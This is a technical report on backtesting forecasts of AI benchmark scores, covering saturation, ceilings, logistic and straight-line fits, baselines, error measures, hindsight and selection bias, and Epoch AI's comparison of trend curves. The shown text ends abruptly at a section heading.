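# Backtesting extrapolations of AI benchmark scores

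## Benchmarks, saturation and why scores are extrapolated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the tasks to an AI model and report the share it got right, usually as a percentage. Because the tasks stay the same, the scores of successive models form a series over time. Forecasters often fit a curve to the early part of such a series to estimate when models will reach a given score. Backtesting checks how well this works by hiding all scores after some past date, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores.

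### What goes into a score

Scoring rules differ a good deal between benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, in which a program compares the model's final answer to a competition problem with the correct one. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and a model solves a task by recovering a secret string called a flag. The main Cybench score gives no partial credit, so each solved task raises it by 2.5 points.

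Scores on small tests are noisy. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), or 6 percentage points for a score of 17.5% on Cybench's 40 tasks. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real software bugs, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in one harness and 76.4% in another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly when the research group upgraded its own harness in February 2026. A forecaster who joined the old results to the new ones would mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

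### Floors and ceilings

The floor is the score a model would get by guessing: 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, and about zero on MATH, which isn't multiple choice. A model can score below the floor, as Epoch AI notes, if it formats its answers wrongly and gets no credit for them. Scores near the floor carry almost no information about progress. In 2020, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, while the largest scored 43.9%. Extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have produced a flat line.

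The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given that some questions are faulty, and it is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, which puts the ceiling at 90–95%. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, which implies a ceiling near 84%. By September 2026 the top model on the Vals AI leaderboard had scored 97.0%, above both estimates.

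So both estimates were too low, at least as hard limits, and a forecaster who had capped the curve at 84%, or even at 95%, would have been wrong. One likely reason is leakage. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory, and a model that remembers the fix can pass a test that a solution written without that knowledge would fail. Some of the tasks judged faulty may also have been just very hard.

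FrontierMath had the opposite fault. It is a set of unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers, from undergraduate to research level. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Epoch AI now uses an error rate of 43% for the old version of Tiers 1–3, which puts the maximum achievable score at 57%. The best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was therefore about 71% of that maximum, but forecasters could not have known this in 2025.

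### The frontier score and saturation

Most forecasts concern the frontier score, which is the best score any model has reached by a given date or at a given amount of compute, and which by definition never falls. On MMLU, it rose to 60% with DeepMind's Gopher (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021) and to 67.6% with Chinchilla (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

The starting point of that series is a matter of judgement. GPT-3 got its 43.9% after seeing a few worked examples. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically on question answering, got 48.9% in the same 2020 paper. The frontier rose by about 16 points a year up to March 2022 if the series starts with GPT-3, and by about 12.5 if it starts with UnifiedQA. A straight line through two points carries that whole difference into its forecast.

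A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, is now saturated. The top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard score between 94.7% and 95.45%, a range smaller than the standard error at that level, which is about 1.5 points. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

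Saturation is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread in scores among the top five models with the expected noise on 60 language benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation on 29. That count is probably slightly too high, because the index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every model is stuck at 30% can also score high (the paper calls this stagnation). Saturation does help with backtesting, because the tester knows the whole curve once a benchmark is saturated.

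The benchmarks below recur throughout this report. Early GPQA Diamond scores are hard to find, and the one here comes from the website AI-Radar; the recent one is from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Several other scores come from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey that covered 2025. The latest FrontierMath score is from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early frontier score | Recent frontier score | Reported by |
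|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition mathematics | 6.9% (March 2021) | Absent from OpenAI's September 2026 results | Hendrycks and colleagues; OpenAI |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 48.9% (September 2020) | Absent from OpenAI's September 2026 results | Hendrycks and colleagues; OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 50.4% (Claude 3 Opus, 2024) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | AI-Radar; Artificial Analysis |
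| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in Python projects | 55.0% (late 2024) | 97.0% (September 2026) | Epoch AI; Vals AI |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest tasks | 17.5% (August 2024) | 82% (end of 2025) | Zhang and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.61 (end of 2024) | 1.13 (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | Very hard original mathematics problems | 2.0% (late 2024, Tiers 1–3) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected Tier 4) | Epoch AI; OpenAI |

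The RE-Bench row does not use percentages. A score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline that human experts set, so a model can exceed 1, up to a theoretical maximum of about 1.82. The 2025 RE-Bench figure also covers only five of the seven tasks. The two scores in the FrontierMath row are on different sets of problems, and the later set is harder. The comparable rise, on the old Tiers 1–3, was from 2.0% to 40.7% in about a year. Developers have moved on from MATH and MMLU to harder tests. MATH's high-school competition problems can hardly separate models that solve nearly all of a research-level set.

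### Why a bounded score traces an S

In a simplified picture of a benchmark, a model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Its score is the share of tasks up to that level. As models improve, the level rises. The score increases slowly while the level passes the few easiest tasks, quickly where many tasks are of similar difficulty, and slowly again among the few hardest.

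Real models sometimes come close to a sharp cutoff between the tasks they can solve and those they can't. Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the fastest human team took on each Cybench task, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes and, without hints, none of the slower ones. Cybench's tasks are spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are more concentrated, with 455 of the 500 in the time bands below one hour, so a modest gain in ability around that level can shift a large part of the score.

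This argument implies only that scores leave the floor, rise, and flatten at the ceiling. The curve need not be symmetrical or have a single steep part, since scores on a benchmark with a clump of easy tasks and a clump of hard ones would rise in two steps. And a smooth S in ability becomes a smooth S in time only if ability grows steadily. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use the logistic curve, the most common kind of S-shaped curve (or sigmoid), and say they chose it mainly for simplicity.

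The logistic curve has one very convenient property. If p is the score as a fraction, t the date and t₀ the date at which p reaches one half, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k sets the steepness. Taking the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), turns this into k(t − t₀), which is a straight line in t. Scores of 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8% have logits of about −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 4.4, so on this scale the climb from 90% to 98.8% is as long as the climb from 50% to 90%.

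A careful forecaster rescales the score before taking logits, so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling 1. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU then becomes about 25%. Near the top, the choice of ceiling can determine whether a benchmark appears to have plenty of room left or almost none. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified has a logit of 1.4 if the ceiling is 100%, 2.1 if it is 90%, and 3.0 if it is 84%.

### Compute and capability indices

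Scores can also be plotted against quantities other than time, such as training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Compute grows with both model size and the amount of training data. Forecasters like it because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, whereas a date stands in for everything that had changed by then. Model size alone is a poor substitute for compute. For example, Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU by 7.6 points despite being much smaller.

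A capability index replaces a model's separate scores on many benchmarks with one number estimated from them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI. The scale has no upper limit, so the index can keep rising after any single benchmark has saturated. A logistic curve converts the index back into an expected score on each benchmark.

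### Why people extrapolate

Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from worry about misuse. Developers and governments want warning before a model can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because safeguards take time to build and a model can't be tested until it exists. The notice can be short. On Cybench, the frontier score rose from 17.5% to 82% in about sixteen months. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order that called for more benchmarks of cyber risk. OpenAI describes forecasting as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for such levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

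In an early extrapolation, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in the MATH paper that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40% if the trend with model size continued. The figure is easy to reproduce from their GPT-2 results. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size, so the remaining 33 points would take some 26 more tenfold increases.

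Models have since passed 40% at a tiny fraction of the projected size. The arithmetic was correct, and the paper concluded that progress would need new algorithms. But the projection assumed that the line would stay straight from 7% to 40% and that nothing except size would change, and the data could not establish either assumption.

Forecasting methods differ mostly in which assumptions of this kind they make, and they fall into four families:

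- Straight-line methods extend the frontier score, or its logit, at a constant rate per year.
- Sigmoid methods fit an entire S-shaped curve to the early scores, including the upper part that no model has reached yet.
- Compute methods relate scores to training compute, and then need an assumption about how much compute future models will use.
- Two-step methods forecast a capability index first and convert the result into a score on the benchmark of interest.

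A backtest measures how far off each method would have been at a given date in the past. It cannot show whether the future will resemble that past. AI-Radar lists GPT-4o at 53.6% on GPQA Diamond and o1, from later in 2024, at 77.3%. o1 was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A backtest that spans 2024 measures each method's error over that jump, but cannot show whether another jump is coming. Backtests also suffer from hindsight, because whoever designs one today already knows how 2024 turned out. Forecasts published in advance avoid that problem and so are stronger evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

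## How a backtest of a benchmark forecast is run

A close fit to old scores is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) describes a regression model that the economist Milton Friedman built in 1945 to predict how long turbine alloys would last under heat. The model fitted the existing data very well, and Friedman used it to recommend two new alloys. It predicted that each would last several hundred hours, but both broke in less than four. Armstrong also cites a study of 13 forecasting methods in which the ranking by fit correlated at 0.49 with the ranking by accuracy one period ahead, but at only 0.2 six periods ahead.

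A backtest therefore scores a method only on data that played no part in the fit. Holding out data leaves less for fitting, which is a problem when a benchmark has only eight frontier scores. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that comparisons on the full sample are simpler and more compelling when the aim is to compare models. But estimating how large a method's errors tend to be requires forecasting held-out data and measuring the errors.

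### The procedure

Backtests of benchmark forecasts mostly follow the same steps:

1. Choose the series, which may cover one benchmark or several, and either the frontier scores or the scores of all models.
2. Set a forecast origin, the past date at which the method's data ends.
3. Fit the curve, estimating every parameter from scores up to that date.
4. Predict the score at one or more forecast horizons (distances from the origin), such as 6 and 12 months.
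5. Subtract the actual scores from the predictions to get the errors.
6. Move the origin forward, add the scores that have come in since, and repeat.

This procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation because the data used for fitting grows at each round. A rolling window drops the oldest scores as it adds new ones, so it adapts faster after a trend break (a lasting change in the level or rate of progress). *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends the expanding window for short series, and benchmark series are nearly always short. It also points out that a test with a single origin yields only one forecast per horizon, and its error may reflect some peculiarity of that period. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out scores at random, is a poor substitute because it mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps between known scores,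 which is easier than extending the series.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the procedure to four measures of progress. The first origin came once each curve had at least four or five data points to fit, which was June 2024 for the Epoch Capabilities Index and January 2025 for a newer machine-learning benchmark. The window then grew by one observation at a time. Epoch AI chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, then calculated errors at the next observation and over all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.

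### A worked example

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark rises by 2 logits a year, from 10% at month 0 to 23% at month 6 and 45% at month 12. A forecaster at month 12, who doesn't know the score is rising linearly in logits, fits a straight line to the three scores and gets a slope of 2.9 percentage points a month. The table compares this line with two methods that need no fitting. "No change" repeats the latest score, and "same gain again" adds 22 points every six months, matching the gain over the last six months.

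| Month | True score | Straight line | "No change" | "Same gain again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 69% | 61% | 45% | 67% |
| 24 | 86% | 79% | 45% | 89% |
| 36 | 98% | 114% | 45% | 133% |

The line is 8 points too low, then 7 too low, then 16 too high. It crosses the true curve around month 29, at about 93%, so a test at that month alone would have found no error. The usual summary is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is 11 points for the line and 41 for "no change". Capping predictions at 100% nearly halves the line's RMSE, to 6, though many people would not think the cap worth reporting.

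The origin then moves forward. At month 18, a line through four scores predicts 87% for month 24, but the true score is 86%. At month 24, a line through five scores predicts 106% for month 30, but the true score is 94%. The three six-month errors are −8, +1 and +12. They average less than 2 points, which makes the method look unbiased, although it is too low early in the climb and too high late in it. A "no change" forecast misses by 24, 17 and 8 points from the same origins, so it beats the uncapped line only at the last one.

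### Baselines

A method is judged only by how much it improves on a forecast that anyone could make. The standard baseline for a time series is "no change", which is the best possible forecast for a random walk, where each step is independent of the ones before. Armstrong cites a test on 98 annual series of product sales in which the "no change" forecast was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods.

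The other common baseline is a constant, such as the average of all past scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that, across 19 fixed models and 12 sets of dated questions, predicting each year's accuracy from the previous year's gave a mean absolute error about a third lower than predicting it from the historical average. The gap should usually be wider for a frontier score, because the score never falls and its average lags behind the latest value. In the worked example, the average is 26%, which is 43 points too low by month 18.

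Neither baseline is hard to beat in the middle of a steep climb. The straight line easily beats "no change" at months 18 and 24, yet "same gain again" misses by only 2 and 3 points there. A backtest without that third column would have credited the line with skill that it didn't have. (At month 36 the ranking reverses, and both predictions are absurd.)

### Measuring the miss

Errors in percentage points are easy to read, but it is less obvious how to combine them. Armstrong advises against using RMSE to compare methods across series, because a few large misses can decide the result. In one large forecasting competition, a reanalysis found that the method with the best RMSE ranked first because of five of the 1,001 series. This was partly due to differences in scale between the series, which percentages avoid, but one trend break can still dominate a backtest on AI benchmarks. The choice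 of error measure also often changes how methods rank. When Armstrong and a colleague ranked 11 methods with six error measures, the median correlation between the rankings was only 0.40.

For forecasts that come with an interval, coverage is how often the interval contains the outcome. An 80% interval should contain it about 80% of the time. If the forecaster in the example had attached a margin of 10 points to the line, the interval would have contained two outcomes out of three, which is compatible with almost any claimed level of confidence. A backtest that reports coverage also has to report the width of the intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the outcome.

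Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used coverage to test forecasts based on training compute. They fitted a boundary that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below, then counted how many models from the next period did. A share below 98% gives a negative coverage error, which means newer models beat the boundary more often than intended. The average size of the error was 2.2 percentage points for a sigmoid boundary and 3.6 for a constant one that ignored compute. They scored the boundary only within the range of compute that both periods shared, so the backtest measures how well it holds over time but doesn't test extrapolation to larger models.

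For planning, the date at which models reach a given score often matters more than the score at a given date. In the worked example, the true score passes 80% halfway through month 22, and the line passes it three months later. The true score passes 98% after about 36 months, six months later than the line. A forecast's error can look quite different in months than in points, especially near the ceiling, where the true curve is nearly flat and a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date. The "no change" forecast never reaches 80%, so the tester must decide in advance how to count a forecast without a date.

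Average accuracy can also hide what a decision-maker cares about. Armstrong gives the example of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant who forecast tornadoes in 1884. Finley was right 917 times out of 934. Somebody who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 920 times but would have missed all 14 tornadoes, 11 of which Finley predicted. Similarly, a forecast of "no change" in benchmark scores can't warn of dangerous capabilities, however well it does on average.

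### Which models and which days

Tashman reviewed tests that hold back data and complained that researchers hadn't formally analysed the choices they made in setting up the tests, which made their studies hard to replicate and compare. Two of these choices matter a lot for AI benchmarks.

A backtest can score forecasts for all models or only for frontier models, those that set a record. Using all models gives many more data points, but most of them come from small or cheap models, and a method can predict those well but predict frontier scores badly. In a backtest by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), of the research programme MATS and the safety organisation Apollo Research, training compute was clearly a better predictor than release date across all models, but the two were almost equally good on frontier models. Using only frontier models also has a drawback, because a record on a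 small benchmark is partly luck.

The other choice is how to weight time. Scoring per release gives more weight to months with more releases. Suppose developers release five models in the first month after the origin, when the forecast is off by 2 points, and one more in the sixth, when it is off by 12. The average error per release is 3.7 points. If the error grows steadily in between, the average error per day over those five months is 7 points. Epoch AI calculated both kinds of average for its release-based data. It also tried two daily series, one that carried the latest record forward and one that drew a straight line from each record to the next. If the origin of a backtest falls between two records, the second series gives the forecast some information from after the origin, because values on the line depend on the later record.

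### Hindsight and revised scores

Hindsight can influence the choice of curve and make the method look more accurate than it is. In the worked example, a straight line through the logits would have had no error, and a tester who had seen the later scores would naturally try it. Epoch AI's eight candidate curves include one with separate trends for reasoning models and all others, a division that few forecasters would have made before o1 came out in late 2024. The same problem arises with ceilings, since a tester could now backtest a 2025 FrontierMath forecast with the corrected maximum of 57%.

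The tester can guard against hindsight by fixing the rule for choosing the curve and the ceiling beforehand, and applying it only to data from before each origin. It is better still to take both from something published before the origin. Some evidence suggests that hindsight does little harm when the method is a fixed procedure. Critics of the 1,001-series competition objected that the data the organisers withheld covered events that had already happened. The organisers then ran a second competition in real time, and its findings were similar. Armstrong takes this as support for backtesting extrapolation methods, but considers tests of human judgement more vulnerable to hindsight. Benchmark forecasts fall between the two, because they are extrapolations but people usually choose the curve, the ceiling and the starting date by judgement.

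Later data can also enter a backtest when the scores are prepared. If a capability index is estimated from all models to date, the results of later models can affect the values of earlier ones. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by re-estimating their index from the data available at each origin, leaving out the benchmark they wanted to predict. Epoch AI took its index values from its own data archive, so later results probably influenced them somewhat.

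Revisions to the scores can bias a backtest's verdict in either direction. The evaluator METR measures a model's task time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of 33 models after changes to the tasks and the testing software. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the task time horizon would grow by a factor of 4.6 at the old rate and 6.9 at the new one.

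A tester who fits a trend to the old estimates and scores the forecast on the new ones will therefore find that it underestimated progress, partly because the test has changed. Using the new estimates throughout usually makes the method look better than it should, because the data are more consistent than what any forecaster had at the time. Some revisions have causes other than new tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the regression used to produce the estimates mistakenly included a penalty term until March 2026.

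Testers can handle revisions by keeping dated copies of the scores. They fit the curve to the copy from the forecast origin, then measure its error against both the first published results and the current ones. The difference between the two errors is the effect of the revisions. Testers also need to record when each score was published, because a model released in June may not get a score until September.

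### Small and selective samples

Moving the origin produces many errors, but few of them are independent. In the worked example, the forecasts for month 24 from months 12 and 18 face the same outcome. Different benchmarks overlap as well, because the same few models set the records on most of them. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

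independent errors. Forty errors with a correlation of 0.5 are then worth about two. This doesn't push the measured error in a particular direction, but it makes the verdict look much firmer than it is.

A short test period biases the result if it contains no trend break. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that if the break comes later, even a test with a moving origin will grossly underestimate the error. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months. The best remedy is to use more varied benchmarks and longer test periods. Until those are available, a tester can check how easily the ranking of curves changes when some data are removed. Epoch AI dropped one release at a time, or one unbroken tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate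 technique, not a formal test.

Testing many methods on one dataset makes the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose eight methods all have a true error of 10 points, and chance shifts each measured error independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the eight will show an error of about 7.2 on average, and the best of twenty about 6.3. Epoch AI had up to 240 error figures per measure of progress, from eight curves, six combinations of data and scoring, and five forecast horizons. Choosing the main forecast horizon beforehand cut that to 48. Armstrong recommends adjusting significance tests for the number of methods compared. A simpler safeguard is to set aside a few benchmarks, pick the best method on the rest, and report its error on the ones set aside. Reporting only the most favourable of several forecast origins creates the same bias, which is harder for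 readers to detect.

The last problem is the choice of benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks are convenient to test on, but using only those can bias the results, because they are the ones on which models kept improving. Suppose ten benchmarks all follow the worked example up to month 12, then five rise to 86% by month 24 and five stall at 50%. A sigmoid that predicts 86% has no error on the first five, while the straight line is off by 7 points. Across all ten, the sigmoid's RMSE is 25 points and the line's is 21. Testing only on the saturated five would therefore reverse the ranking and leave out every forecast that was too optimistic.

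Published lists of benchmarks can have a milder form of this bias. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from AI developers, but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had sufficiently up-to-date leaderboards. That selection makes sense for a study of saturation, but a backtest on the same list would miss many benchmarks that developers tried and dropped. A backtest that needs a long series of scores can have the opposite bias, because it excludes benchmarks that saturated within a few months and so favours those whose scores rose slowly.

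The remedy is to select benchmarks using only information available at the forecast origin, for example by taking every benchmark with at least four frontier scores by that date, and to keep them all regardless of later scores. This includes benchmarks on which models have still not reached the forecast level. If models were forecast to reach 80% by December 2025 and have not done so by December 2026, the forecast is already known to be at least a year too early.

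## Straight-line trends over time

A straight line is the simplest forecast that allows for progress. It assumes that a quantity rises by the same amount every year, and how long that can hold depends on which quantity the forecaster plots.

### What the line assumes on each scale

A straight line fitted to raw scores assumes a constant gain in percentage points, which can't last because scores can't exceed 100%. The frontier score on MMLU rose about 16 points a year from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, and at that pace it would have passed 100% in the spring of 2024. The line becomes inaccurate well before that point. If a score p follows a logistic curve, its slope is k·p(1−p), which is greatest at 50%. The slope falls to 64% of its maximum when the score reaches 80%, and to 36% when it reaches 90%. A straight line is therefore a fair approximation only between about 20% and 80%, and models crossed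 nearly all of that range on Cybench in sixteen months.

A straight line on a logit scale means that the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor every year. A gain of 2 logits a year, for example, multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The predicted score approaches the ceiling without crossing it, so the line can stay straight indefinitely. But the line becomes very hard to check as scores near the ceiling. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, one more correct answer adds 0.02 logits to a model that gets half of them right, but 0.7 logits to a model that already gets 196. At 2 logits a year, a gain of 0.7 logits is about four months of progress.

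A capability index avoids this problem by moving on to harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues model the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function and α sets the steepness for that benchmark. The logit of the score is then α(C − D). If C rises in a straight line, the logit does too on every benchmark, so the index line makes the same assumption as a logit line but for all benchmarks at once. The price is the further assumption that one number can describe a model's ability.

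The logarithm of the task time horizon turns out to be a close relative. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate as a function of t, the time that skilled people need for a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a version with the same steepness β for every model predicts held-out results better than METR's original version. It has the form

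logit(p) = a − β log₂ t,

where a is the model's ability. Setting p to one half gives a task time horizon of 2^(a/β), whose logarithm to base 2 is a/β. A straight line on this scale means that the task time horizon doubles at regular intervals. With each doubling, the logit of a model's success rate on tasks of any given length rises by β.

A straight line on any of the three scales therefore means that ability, measured in logits, grows at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues compared two of the scales and found a roughly linear relation between their index and the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. Trends can stay straight for a long time because none of the scales has a built-in maximum, though progress doesn't have to follow a line on them. Nguyen and Fithian note that the estimates of task time horizon don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a fact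 about the models and tasks.

Equal steps on these scales may not be equally hard. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI models, they found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

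### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI compared a single straight line with seven alternatives, using the expanding-window procedure described above. It applied them to four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data from March 2022 onwards;
- the natural logarithm of METR's task time horizon;
- a mathematics index that combines the hardest level of MATH, FrontierMath, mock versions of a US competition called AIME, and results from the website MathArena;
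- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

In the formulas below, y is the measure of progress and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new rate |
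| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint chosen from the data | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Annual gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at date t₀ |

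The METR series is the logarithm of the task time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that the horizon's growth rate also grows exponentially.

Separating reasoning models from other models gave the lowest RMSE over six months across the first three measures. On these, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This held whether Epoch AI used only models that set records, all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or daily values.

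Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This seriously limits long forecasts, because a steeper line and a hyperbola can be almost indistinguishable for six months and still give very different values three years out.

On WeirdML V2, the single line did better. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test had little power to detect a change.

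The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### The break in 2024

The reasoning split describes past scores well, but nobody could have drawn it before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's earliest forecast origin was January 2024, for the METR series, and the first reasoning model came out that September. The second line needed at least two data points from reasoning models to have a slope, so any advantage of the split over a single line must come from later origins. Since the study appeared in April 2026, the last origin with a full six months of later data was around October 2025. The evidence for the split's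 success therefore comes from about a year of origins, all after the first reasoning model's release.

The cause is less clear than the name suggests. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. A forecaster who foresaw one of these changes would still have had to guess its effect on the trend.

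Ho and colleagues looked for the break without labelling any models as reasoning models. They fitted two lines to the frontier scores on their index, and the best-fitting breakpoint was April 2024. The scores rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Under their conversion to task time horizons, these rates correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. The breakpoint is about five months before the first reasoning model, which seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. However, if the two lines have to meet, the fit can't represent a sudden jump and will tend to bend too early.

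Ho and colleagues drew a single straight line through the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They had deliberately picked the date least favourable to the forecast, just before reasoning models arrived.

A forecaster who relied on the rate before April 2024 would have missed by more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the index in June 2024, and adding 0.352 units a year gives 2.21 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65 that month, so the predicted rise was a little under half of the actual one. At the earlier rate, scores wouldn't have reached 2.65 until November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5 did. Both calculations use index values estimated with later data, which a forecaster in 2024 wouldn't have had.

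A single line did better on WeirdML, though not at first. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task time horizons, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An exponential through the whole series doubles every 4.8 months. If a forecaster had fitted only the first three models in its table, up to June 2024, the doubling time would have been 5.5 months, with these results:

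| Date | Model | Forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 2.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 hours | 14.5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 hours | 38 hours |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4 after three months, 1.4 after fourteen and 1.7 after twenty. The early miss came from o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which was well above the trend line. Later models were closer to it. But there are only three points, and the interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so some of this accuracy is luck.

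Forecasters may also have been unable to spot the break soon after it happened. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data. When they doubled the rate of progress, the method detected the change within two or three months at a realistic level of noise. When they left the rate unchanged, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The method counted a change as an acceleration only if the rate at least doubled, so the real break, at 1.95 times the earlier rate, fell just short.

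Opinions in the field also changed slowly. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time of METR's task time horizon was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures suggest a milder and later acceleration than Ho and colleagues found. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 it was still unclear whether the recent rate was faster than the long-run trend.

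Some of the apparent break in METR's series may come from its scale. On the revised tasks, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a task time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. Between those releases, models crossed most of the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so a modest gain in ability would have looked like a large one. The scale can't explain the whole break, because Epoch AI also found an acceleration on its capability index and in mathematics.

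### METR's trend after March 2025

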